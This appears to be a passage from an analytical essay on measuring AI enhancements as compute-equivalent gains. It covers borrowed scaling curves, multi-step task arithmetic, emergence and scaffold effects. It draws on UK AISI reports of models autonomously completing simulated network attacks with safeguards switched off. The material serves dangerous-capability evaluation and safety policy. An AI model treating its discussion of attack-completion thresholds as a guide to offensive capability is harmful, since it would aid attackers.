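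Pass-or-fail scoring can hide progress. If an attack has ten steps and a model must get all of them right, a model that succeeds at each step half the time completes the attack about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it completes about one attempt in ten, and at 95% about six in ten. The curve for the whole attack would look flat for a long time while the model's skill at each step improved steadily. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, therefore recommends tasks that correspond to single steps on the way to harm. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which tests research in computer science, records how far each run finished above or below a human reference, so a near miss counts for more than a run that falls far short.

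WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, would provide the closest thing to a scaling curve for dangerous knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses it to estimate dangerous capability in open models. Compute figures have been published for some open model families, so an evaluator could plot their WMDP scores against compute. But the resulting CEG would measure only exam knowledge, because the questions are mostly harmless and choosing among four answers is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work.

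### Borrowing a curve from general capability

If the dangerous task has no scaling curve, an evaluator can try to borrow one from other tasks. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues developed a four-step method for this that uses public models instead of training new ones. They called the results observational scaling laws.

1. Collect ordinary test scores for many models. They used 77 models from 21 families, with tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and so on.
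2. Look for a few underlying abilities that account for the scores. A standard technique, principal component analysis, found that a single component, close to a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for about 80% of the variation between models. Three components accounted for about 97%.
3. Relate those abilities to the harder task that is of interest, using an S-curve. This step can include models whose compute is secret, since it needs only their scores.
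4. Relate the abilities to compute within one family whose compute is known. Within each family, the main component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

Ruan and colleagues used Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, for the last step. They could then ask how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match any other model on the harder task. If P is a model's ability on that task, as the S-curve measures it, and the Llama 2 models follow the line P = w × log(C) + b, then

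log(equivalent compute) = (P − b)/w

This works like the formula for the CEG, except that the slope w comes from Llama 2, whatever model the evaluator is studying.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the method to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and it predicted the scores of 30 larger models well. Its predictions were more accurate than those based on compute, and it worked even on tasks such as unscrambling words, where earlier researchers had thought that ability appeared suddenly at a certain scale. They also published their predictions and then checked them against 20 models released later.

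Their evidence on agents is thinner. They accurately predicted the scores of the best models on two agent benchmarks from those of weaker models, but they tested these predictions on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one benchmark and only GPT-4 for the other.

Ruan and colleagues also applied the method to enhancements, including chain-of-thought prompting on grade-school mathematics. They fitted one curve to models without the enhancement and another to models with it. The horizontal distance between the curves is a CEG, in units of Llama 2 compute. They estimated that such an analysis takes 10 to 20 models.

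Borrowing a curve removes the need for a single model family with known training compute, but someone still has to run about a dozen models on the dangerous task and get scores that are neither all failures nor all successes. That is feasible for Cybench, but much harder for a private biology evaluation that a company runs only on its newest model.

### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to cope with missing scores. They gave every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, all on one scale, and assumed that

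score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve.

A computer then searches for the values that best fit the published results. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Two models' capability values can be compared even if the models were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. This also helps with saturation, because harder benchmarks can still distinguish between models when easy ones no longer do. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different numerical scale.

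The scale doesn't include compute, so converting it to compute takes a second model. Ho and colleagues assumed that capability equals k × log(compute) + b, using natural logarithms, where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k within model families that used the same training recipe, but only three families had enough data, all generations of Meta's Llama. Using the average k, they calculated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. Their range ran from 1, which would mean algorithms don't improve at all, to 50, which would mean a year of research replaces 98% of the compute.

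Other methods applied to the same data did not narrow this down. Estimating k from all the models at once gave a factor as low as 2.7 a year. Direct comparisons between models of similar capability gave factors from 2 to 400, though Ho and colleagues consider that method unreliable.

The same uncertainty would affect any enhancement an evaluator converted into compute through this scale. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, and o1 at its highest reasoning setting has 2.28. Dividing the difference of 0.51 by each family's k and taking the exponential gives the last column below.

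| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) | Compute multiple from GPT-4o to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times (2–10) | 17 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1–10) | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7–50) | 70 |

The multiple from GPT-4o to o1 could be 13 or 70, depending on which generation of Llama models supplies the slope, and neither model belongs to the Llama family. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 slope less but had no strong reason to exclude it. Even so, this case is easier than a dangerous task with no scaling curve, because both models have scores on many ordinary benchmarks.

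### Does general capability predict dangerous capability?

A borrowed curve is useful only if the dangerous task follows general capability. Pimpale and colleagues used 38 models to test how well several measures predict scores on individual benchmarks. They repeatedly fitted S-curves to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. The root-mean-square error was 6.8 percentage points with a general component taken from the other benchmarks, like the one Ruan and colleagues used. It was 8.0 points with ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers, 10.2 with training compute and 14.6 with release date.

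An error of 7 points is small for a forecast but not for a conversion into compute. On a test where a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a 7-point error corresponds to a factor of about 3 in compute, and a 10-point error to a factor of nearly 5.

None of the six benchmarks in that check measured a dangerous capability or the work of an agent. Pimpale and colleagues then ran 17 models on Cybench with a simple scaffold and used the voters' ratings to forecast future scores. They predicted that the best models would score 55% in January 2026 with the simple scaffold and 66% with the best public ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, the corresponding forecasts were 54% and 87%. They suggest scaffolds made less difference on Cybench because people had put far less work into developing scaffolds for it. A CEG for scaffolding on Cybench would have been low for the same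 reason, even if good scaffolds could have raised scores much more.

The forecast for autonomous AI research was much less precise. METR supplied scores for eight models on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

Ho and colleagues found a closer relationship between their capability values and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. The capability values accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons (R² = 0.85). But most of METR's tasks involve software, as do many of the benchmarks behind the capability values. Those benchmarks include Cybench but no biosecurity test, so the fit is not evidence about biological weapons.

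*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks containing 23 tasks. Most of the tasks ranked models along one dominant axis, from weaker to stronger, rather than measuring distinct security skills. This gives some support to using a single curve for cyber tasks. But the axis comes from comparing cyber tasks with one another, so it could reflect general ability or a skill specific to security. Scores also changed with the details of how an evaluator ran the test, which adds noise to any slope.

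Specialised training can make a model better at cyber tasks than its general ability would predict. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes OpenAegis, which is the open model Qwen 3.5 with further training on security tasks. With the same scaffold, tools and one-hour limit, the original model solved 29.6% of CyberGym tasks and OpenAegis solved 58.1%. OpenAegis also beat two larger general-purpose models, GLM 5.2 by 14.8 points and Kimi K2.7 by 6.4. If the extra training left Qwen's general abilities unchanged, a prediction based on them would have been 28.5 points too low, about four times the typical error that Pimpale and colleagues found.

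The 28.5-point gain in OpenAegis is clear, but without a scaling curve, an evaluator cannot convert it into compute. The larger models in the comparison come from other developers with other training methods, so their scores do not show how Qwen would have improved with scale.

When Ho and colleagues chose data for their index of general capability, they avoided models that developers had heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, and they left out the many special scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense because such systems would distort the index, but it means that the index fits well for models without the kind of enhancement that a CEG is supposed to measure. A strong correlation among ordinary models doesn't show that an enhanced model will stay on the same line.

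### When a borrowed curve is good enough

Without its own curve, a CEG for a dangerous task is an analogy. A CEG of 10 then means that the enhancement helped as much as ten times the training compute on tasks that people have measured, and that the dangerous task is probably similar. Lifland and colleagues drew this analogy openly. They anchored their forecasts to compute because dangerous capabilities are so hard to extrapolate, and they adjusted published CEGs to fit a hypothetical "average task". WebGPT's browser, for instance, seemed to improve question answering about as much as 20 times the compute would. They judged that it would help with roughly two of the five kinds of task they cared about, so they multiplied 20 by two fifths to get an untested estimate of 8. They acknowledge that the average task is ill-defined, and recommend studying benchmarks in the dangerous domain directly.

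The analogy is most reasonable when the enhancement is general and the dangerous task resembles those already measured. Suppose longer reasoning gives a model similar gains in programming, mathematics and science. Much of cybersecurity is programming, and Ruan and colleagues found that programming scores were especially useful for predicting how well models work as agents. It would be fair to expect roughly the same gain on cyber tasks, given as a range that covers the different slopes. The analogy is poor for an enhancement aimed at one field, such as the training behind OpenAegis or a database of laboratory protocols, and for tasks that depend on skills that ordinary benchmarks don't test, including much practical laboratory work.

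Companies are better placed than outsiders to replace the analogy with a measurement, because they know their own training compute and usually have smaller models trained in a similar way. They could run their private tests on all of these models and publish the slope without revealing the questions. If the smaller models all score zero, a company could still measure the separate steps of the task, but it would have no slope for the whole task.

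## Does a fixed multiple of compute bring a model equally close to every danger threshold?

Suppose a company did have a scaling curve for every dangerous task, and calculated that a new scaffold's CEG was equivalent to ten times the training compute on each one. The company still would not know how much closer the scaffold had brought its model to causing harm. A model becomes dangerous when it can complete a specific task, and it is closer to completing some tasks than others. A tenfold gain would take it past a threshold that requires four times its training compute, but leave it well short of one that requires a hundred times.

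Results on harmless tasks show how much these distances can vary. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the training compute at which models first did clearly better than chance on various tests. GPT-3 models could add and subtract three-digit numbers from about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and four- and five-digit numbers from 3.1 × 10²³. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, only the largest PaLM succeeded, at 2.5 × 10²⁴. A model trained with 10²² FLOP would need about 2, 31 and 250 times its compute to reach these points, so ten times the compute would have been enough only for the three-digit arithmetic. The distances are rough, because developers trained only a few sizes of each model and the tests involved different model families. Google's LaMDA needed roughly five times as much compute as GPT-3 for the same arithmetic.

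In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to use the same sixfold compute buffer for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. This can work if each domain has its own warning test. But to set a test that models pass six times short of the compute needed to reach the danger threshold, the company would have to know how much compute separates the two in that domain.

### The arithmetic of a long task

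Many dangerous tasks consist of a series of steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent and a model succeeds at each with probability p, it completes all n of them with probability pⁿ. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 97% therefore raises the success rate on a 32-step task from about 3% to about 38%.

To connect this to compute, assume that every tenfold increase in training compute cuts the failure rate per step to three tenths of its previous value. The assumption is invented for illustration, but it describes steady improvement with no jumps. Three tasks made of the same kind of step then look like this:

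| Compute, as a multiple of the starting model's | Failure rate per step | 8-step task completed | 32-step task completed | 100-step task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 43% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 3% | 78% | 38% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 93% | 75% | 40% |

If danger starts when a model completes the task half the time, the starting model needs 1.4 times its compute to reach the threshold for the 8-step task, 19 times for the 32-step task, and about 170 times for the 100-step task. An enhancement equivalent to exactly ten times the compute on every step takes the model past only the first threshold.

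Setting the threshold at a 50% success rate is arbitrary, and the right figure depends on the attacker. An attacker who can retry unnoticed has an even chance of at least one success in twenty attempts when each succeeds only 3.4% of the time, but one who gets a single try needs a far more reliable model. The same task can therefore have several danger thresholds, each requiring a different increase in compute.

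### When steps are linked or errors can be repaired

Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose a model interprets the situation correctly in half of its runs and then succeeds at 99% of steps, while in the other half it misinterprets the situation and succeeds at 81%. Its average success rate per step is still 90%, but it completes the 32-step task in about 36% of runs, compared with 3% if the steps were independent. In the extreme case, a single cause makes all the steps in a run succeed or fail together, and the model completes the task in 90% of runs.

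Steps can also differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps but only 10% of the time at the remaining one, its average success rate per step is 96%, yet it completes the task in just 7% of runs. An enhancement that helps only with the 31 easy steps can raise the completion rate to 10% at most. One that raises the hard step from 10% to 50% multiplies the completion rate by five, even though the average per step rises by only about one point.

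Repairing errors makes an even larger difference. If a model notices each failure and gets a second, independent attempt, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and it completes the 32-step task about 72% of the time. A third attempt raises that to about 97%. A scaffold that only allows one retry would therefore add 9 points on a single-step test and about 69 points on the long task. A retry doesn't help after a mistake that can't be undone, such as alerting a defender. The model also has to recognise its own errors, which it may not do. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a cybersecurity benchmark from a company that tests AI models, found that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they must sequence the tasks or fix problems they caused.

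### The UK's simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a task of this kind. Its cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never reached the end. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs.

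The average rose by six steps and complete attacks rose from zero to three, so pass-or-fail scoring would have hidden how far Opus 4.6 had already got.

The results don't fit independent, equally difficult steps very well. If each run ended at its first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95% per step, and it should have finished roughly two of its ten runs. It finished none, but this is only weak evidence because it would happen by chance about one time in eleven. The unfinished Mythos runs are more informative. Mythos averaged 22 steps over ten runs and completed three, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, whereas independent, equally difficult steps would give an average of about 12. The runs may have got stuck on a difficult stretch or run out of tokens. AISI found that models kept making progress as it raised the token limit.

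AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. With so few runs, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the later Mythos also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. AISI notes that a developer can change a model's abilities noticeably between releases, so an evaluator who waits for the next release may miss a threshold.

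These results also show that the distance to a threshold varies between tasks. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level single tasks and finished 30% of its runs on The Last Ones. It finished none of its runs on Cooling Tower, where it got stuck on the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on a set of expert-level tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. GPT-5.4 never finished The Last Ones.

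The gap between two models also depends on the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with those that developers keep private. GLM-5.2, an open model, matched Opus 4.6 on single tasks, which put it four months behind. On the simulated networks it matched only the older Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. On one of these networks, The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it cannot tell from such results whether a model lacked the skill for one step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks.

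AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and that both newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

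The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The main ones were that the network was small, no human defenders responded, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026) because it believes the models can do more than they showed.

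AISI's posts compare these models by steps, tokens and release dates, but don't give their training compute. The posts are good evidence that models are closer to the thresholds for some tasks than for others, but they can't show how far away those thresholds are in compute.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In the chained-steps calculation, a steep rise in completed tasks comes from steady progress on each step. Some researchers argue that the underlying abilities can also appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance on tasks that need such an ability stays near chance over a wide range of compute and then climbs.

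On the Word in Context benchmark, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's much larger PaLM later scored well above chance without the changes OpenAI had proposed.

Wei and colleagues extend the idea to enhancements. In one experiment, fine-tuning models to follow instructions lowered the scores of models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less, and raised the scores only of those trained with around 10²³ FLOP.

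Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a score that gives credit only for an exact answer can jump while the probability the model assigns to the right words improves smoothly. A five-digit sum is like the 32-step task on a smaller scale, because every digit has to be right.

Wei and colleagues had already found something similar. On six of their tasks, the models' prediction error fell with scale while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring did not fully explain the jumps in scores, since scores also jumped on classification tests, where the model only has to choose one answer. They also could not use the smooth fall in error to predict the scale at which the score would rise.

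Later work has defended some of the jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that certain abilities appear when a model's training loss falls to a tipping point, and that the tipping point remained when they switched to continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another kind of discontinuity, in which models trained from different random starting points fall into two groups, with little in between. An average over many models could rise smoothly even if each model either had the ability or lacked it.

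Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a different explanation for some flat stretches. As models grew, their results on hard questions fell and then rose, while their results on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. The two patterns cancelled out for a while, so overall performance looked flat. It rose sharply when results on the easy questions began to improve again.

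The metric therefore explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* likewise concludes that the answer depends on the task. Neither view supports using a single multiplier for every threshold. If abilities do jump, it is hard to know in advance how much compute they require, and if only the scores jump, a 100-step task still takes much more compute to complete than an 8-step one.

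### A jump in ability, in score or in consequences

The emergence debate concerns jumps in ability, which are abrupt changes in what a model can do, and jumps in score, which may come only from how a test awards credit. A safety policy also has to consider jumps in consequences, which are abrupt changes in the harm that people or models can cause. These can happen even when ability and partial-credit scores both rise smoothly.

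An attacker using a model that can do 31 of the 32 steps in an attack still needs an expert for the remaining step, and experts are scarce. If the next model can do that step too, it has improved by about as much as the previous model did, but now anyone with access to it can carry out the attack and run many copies of the model at once. Google DeepMind used similar reasoning in its 2024 framework. It noted that people with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations, and set its threshold at full automation because that would make such attacks much cheaper and possible at scale.

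OpenAI also defines its highest cyber threshold, Critical, by what a model can complete. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Compute is not part of either condition, and a model that completes most of an attack but not all of it does not meet the second.

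The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra brought different gains on different tests. On Zero Energy, success went from no runs to every completed run. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. (The improvement may be larger than scores capped at 100% can show.) The consequences are harder to judge. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British business networks on their own. He also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

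The consequences of AI can grow suddenly even if the best models don't improve. Once people can download and modify a model, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. If he is right, many more people will have access to an ability that already exists, and measures of frontier progress won't reflect the change.

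### Can smooth measures give early warning?

Defenders of compute-based planning can argue that, as long as some underlying measure improves smoothly, evaluators can anticipate sudden consequences by tracking and extrapolating it. Evaluators had this kind of warning from the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 was halfway through before any model had finished, so a complete attack was clearly a realistic prospect.

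Predicting when a model will reach a threshold is much harder. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 40 individual steps and it succeeds at 36, or 90%. A standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 77% to 96%. If 32 such steps were independent, the chance of completing all of them would be between about 0.02% and 27%. With 400 trials at the same success rate, the range narrows to between 1% and 8%, but the calculation still doesn't account for dependence between steps or for the model repairing its errors.

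Wu and Lo designed a method that can predict, in favourable conditions, where overall performance will start to rise sharply. It groups questions by difficulty and follows each group's trend separately. The method needs many questions of varying difficulty and results from several models below the threshold, and both are hard to get for dangerous tasks.

AISI's record on cyber tasks is the best available test of early warning for a dangerous capability. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI cautioned that its data do not show when AI will reach any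 particular threshold.

AISI also wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved it and came out only five months after the first completion of The Last Ones. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report on AISI's statement, the institute had kept revising its forecasts upward during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted.

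These forecasts were by date, though, and such a forecast can be wrong just because developers used more compute or improved their methods faster than expected. A company that knows its own effective compute might have predicted the same results better. Forecasting from effective compute would be a fair test of compute-based early warning, but it would require measuring performance on each dangerous task separately, on several models, before any of them crossed the threshold.

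## Can an enhancement enable something that more training alone would not?

A forecast based on effective compute can only cover abilities that more compute would bring, but some abilities depend on something else, such as access to tools. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it can't run a program, send an email or mix two liquids, however long its developer trains it. It may be able to do all three if it is connected to a computer or a robot.

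### Tasks that a bare model cannot attempt

The chemistry agent mentioned earlier, which Boiko and colleagues built in 2023, combined several copies of GPT-4 with laboratory equipment. According to Davidson and colleagues, it needed only a short request, such as one to make ibuprofen, to search the web, work out a procedure, and write code for a liquid-handling robot and instructions for the people assisting it. It could also interpret results and detect when its code had failed.

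The CEG of the equipment is undefined, because no amount of training compute would let a model without it synthesise anything, whereas GPT-4 synthesises several substances with it. As with a flat scaling curve, calling the CEG infinite doesn't help, since equipment that worked one time in fifty would also get an infinite CEG.

The larger models at least answered the TruthfulQA questions, but in the chemistry case the model without the enhancement produces nothing to score. Its failure therefore isn't evidence of how much chemistry it knows.

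Davidson and colleagues declined to give a CEG for most scaffolds for this reason. LATS was an exception because HumanEval tasks require only code, which a bare model can write as text. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing programs and saving the useful ones, has no bare-model baseline.

A scaffold usually gives the model access to things outside itself, such as files, websites or instruments, and organises its work by splitting up the task, storing notes and prompting the model to try again after a failure. A more capable model might need less help with organisation, so that part of the gain could have a compute equivalent, but the part that comes from access could not.

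Whether a model can do a task without an enhancement also depends on whether a person helps it. A person could type a bare model's commands into a terminal or carry out its written procedure by hand. The task would then have a baseline score, but the score would depend partly on the person's skill.

### A larger model without tools and a weak model with them

Lifland and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute and enhancements each provide abilities that are hard to get from the other. In their first example, they thought it would probably be very hard to get a then-hypothetical GPT-6 without internet access to beat GPT-4 with internet access at tasks that require taking actions online.

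Their second example was GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. They thought it practically impossible to find enhancements that would raise it to GPT-4's level at competitive programming. If no enhanced GPT-2 can match GPT-4, then matching an enhanced GPT-2 always takes less training compute than GPT-4 used, so the CEG must be less than the ratio between the two models' training compute. Lifland and colleagues put this limit at just under four tenfold increases, or a factor of 10,000.

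The paper offers the GPT-2 case as an aid to intuition and does not test it experimentally. The case also depends on what counts as an enhancement. The paper includes only techniques that cost at most 10% as much as the original training and make the model at most 100 times as expensive to run. Without limits like these, retraining GPT-2 from scratch would count as an enhancement.

An enhancement's effect also depends on the tools it gives the model. A scaffold that sent each of GPT-2's problems to GPT-4 and returned GPT-4's answer would immediately perform at GPT-4's level. Orca, one of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed, is a milder case. Its developers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. Davidson and colleagues point out that this method can't improve the best existing model,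 because it needs a better one as a teacher.

"More training alone" is also unclear. Lifland and colleagues ask whether developers may adjust their methods or only add chips, in which case CEGs would probably become very large very quickly. If developers may adjust their methods, someone has to decide which adjustments count. For example, OpenAI's demonstrations for WebGPT were a kind of training, but the model still needed a browser.

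### Gains from inference, systems and restricted assets

Goemans and colleagues sort the gains that do not come from improving the base model into three kinds. This helps to answer whether each kind could be converted into training compute, though they do not ask that question themselves.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computation when the model runs. It can have a training-compute equivalent, because an evaluator can give the same test to a small model given more inference time and a large model that answers immediately. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that raised Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, to the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Both examples compare models from different developers. They suggest that extra inference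 can make up for a weaker model on some tests, but they don't show how much additional training compute would produce the same gain.

*Systems gain* comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Some of these enhancements have a compute equivalent, such as a better prompt on a written test, but others, such as a connection to a laboratory robot, do not. The main example is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people responsible for fixing it. This shows that a model with these tools could find a real flaw, but not how much the debugger contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same model without the debugger, or with a larger model.

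*Asset gain* comes from things that the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware. It has a compute equivalent only if a better model could work out what the asset contains. A government's list of undisclosed software flaws might have one, since a stronger model could find some of those flaws itself. A decryption key does not, because a properly chosen key is random and can't be learned from any amount of training text. Unpublished laboratory results probably fall in between.

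Asset gain has the least evidence of the three. The only figure Goemans and colleagues give, the factor of 1,000 discussed earlier, did not come from restricted material. A developer can't easily produce a better figure, because running the test requires the asset.

Goemans and colleagues also expect gains from putting models into robots, from models that keep learning after release, and from many models interacting. A robot body is another form of access. Continued learning is arguably more training, so it could have a compute equivalent. Effects that arise from millions of interacting models are not a property of any one model, and the baseline for measuring them is unclear.

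A critic could object that the base model is still the main constraint, and that controlling frontier models is therefore enough, since Big Sleep and other well-known agents ran on models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that enhancements raise the level of ability that is widely available, so more people can do dangerous things, even if the most dangerous ones still require the best models. They want to supplement rules for models, not replace them.

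This reply leaves most of the objection intact, including the claim that a weak model limits what a scaffold can achieve. The paper also argues elsewhere that complex scaffolds can bring increasing returns as the underlying model improves, which strengthens the objection. But if ordinary models with good tools can reach a danger threshold, it matters little that better models would go further.

### Giving both models the same tools

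Davidson and colleagues suggest restoring the missing baseline by comparing one agent with another. An evaluator gives a small and a large model the same basic scaffold, measures how much the extra training compute helps, and then gives the small model the improved scaffold.

Suppose the small model scores 20% with the basic scaffold and 35% with the improved one, and a model trained with ten times the compute scores 30% with the basic scaffold. The improved scaffold adds 15 points and a tenfold increase in compute adds 10, so the CEG is 10^(15/10), or about 32.

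Every quantity in that calculation exists, so the ratio is defined. But if both models have the laboratory robot, the CEG measures only improvements in how the agent plans and uses the robot. It no longer includes the value of having a robot, which may be what matters for a safety policy.

The answer also depends on the basic scaffold. If a different one left the small model's two scores unchanged but let the larger model reach 50%, a tenfold increase in compute would be worth 30 points and the CEG would fall to about 3. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a change of this size in a small experiment with three models and four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. One scaffold tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Tripling the points gained per tenfold increase in compute reduces a CEG to its cube root, though each combination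 in the experiment had only 15 tasks, so the gap amounts to a handful of tasks.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can also reverse model rankings within a benchmark. If the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, the slope would be negative and the formula would fail again.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how often this is likely to be a problem, using nearly 30,000 runs from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tests models in both general-purpose and task-specific scaffolds. For each of nine benchmarks, they estimated how far two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the intervals are wide, and the 95% interval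 for the web-browsing test ran from almost 0 to 0.58.

Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the scaffolds. An evaluator who wants an agent-to-agent CEG would do better to repeat the comparison in several scaffolds and report the range.

Even identical tools may not be a fair test. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that proprietary models perform best in their own makers' agent software. An evaluator could give each model the scaffold that suits it best, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. But then the small and large models would differ in scaffold as well as in compute.

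### How much comes from the model and how much from the scaffold?

Several recent studies have tested the same models in several scaffolds, which many of the studies call harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) has the cleanest design. It tested five open models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, with the same computing set-up and time limits. The tasks included clinical calculations, searches through long patient histories and hospital administration in a web browser.

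Wang and colleagues split the variation in average scores into four parts: the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and chance differences between repeated runs. The interaction captures whether a scaffold suits some models better than others.

Three other sources mainly cover general agent tasks and software engineering. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates the effects of eight models and four scaffolds across a collection of agent benchmarks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses entries on the public SWE-bench leaderboard. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports the results of Claw-SWE-Bench, in which Zheng and colleagues held the prompt, budget and scoring fixed.

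| Source | Combinations compared | Effect of the model | Effect of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All 25 pairs of 5 models and 5 scaffolds | 58% of the variance | 12%, plus 12% from the interaction |
| Hardy and colleagues | 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with many pairs missing | Not clearly larger than the scaffold's | Not clearly larger than the model's |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 models and 4 scaffolds | Range 5.2 times the scaffolds' | Range of about 9 points |
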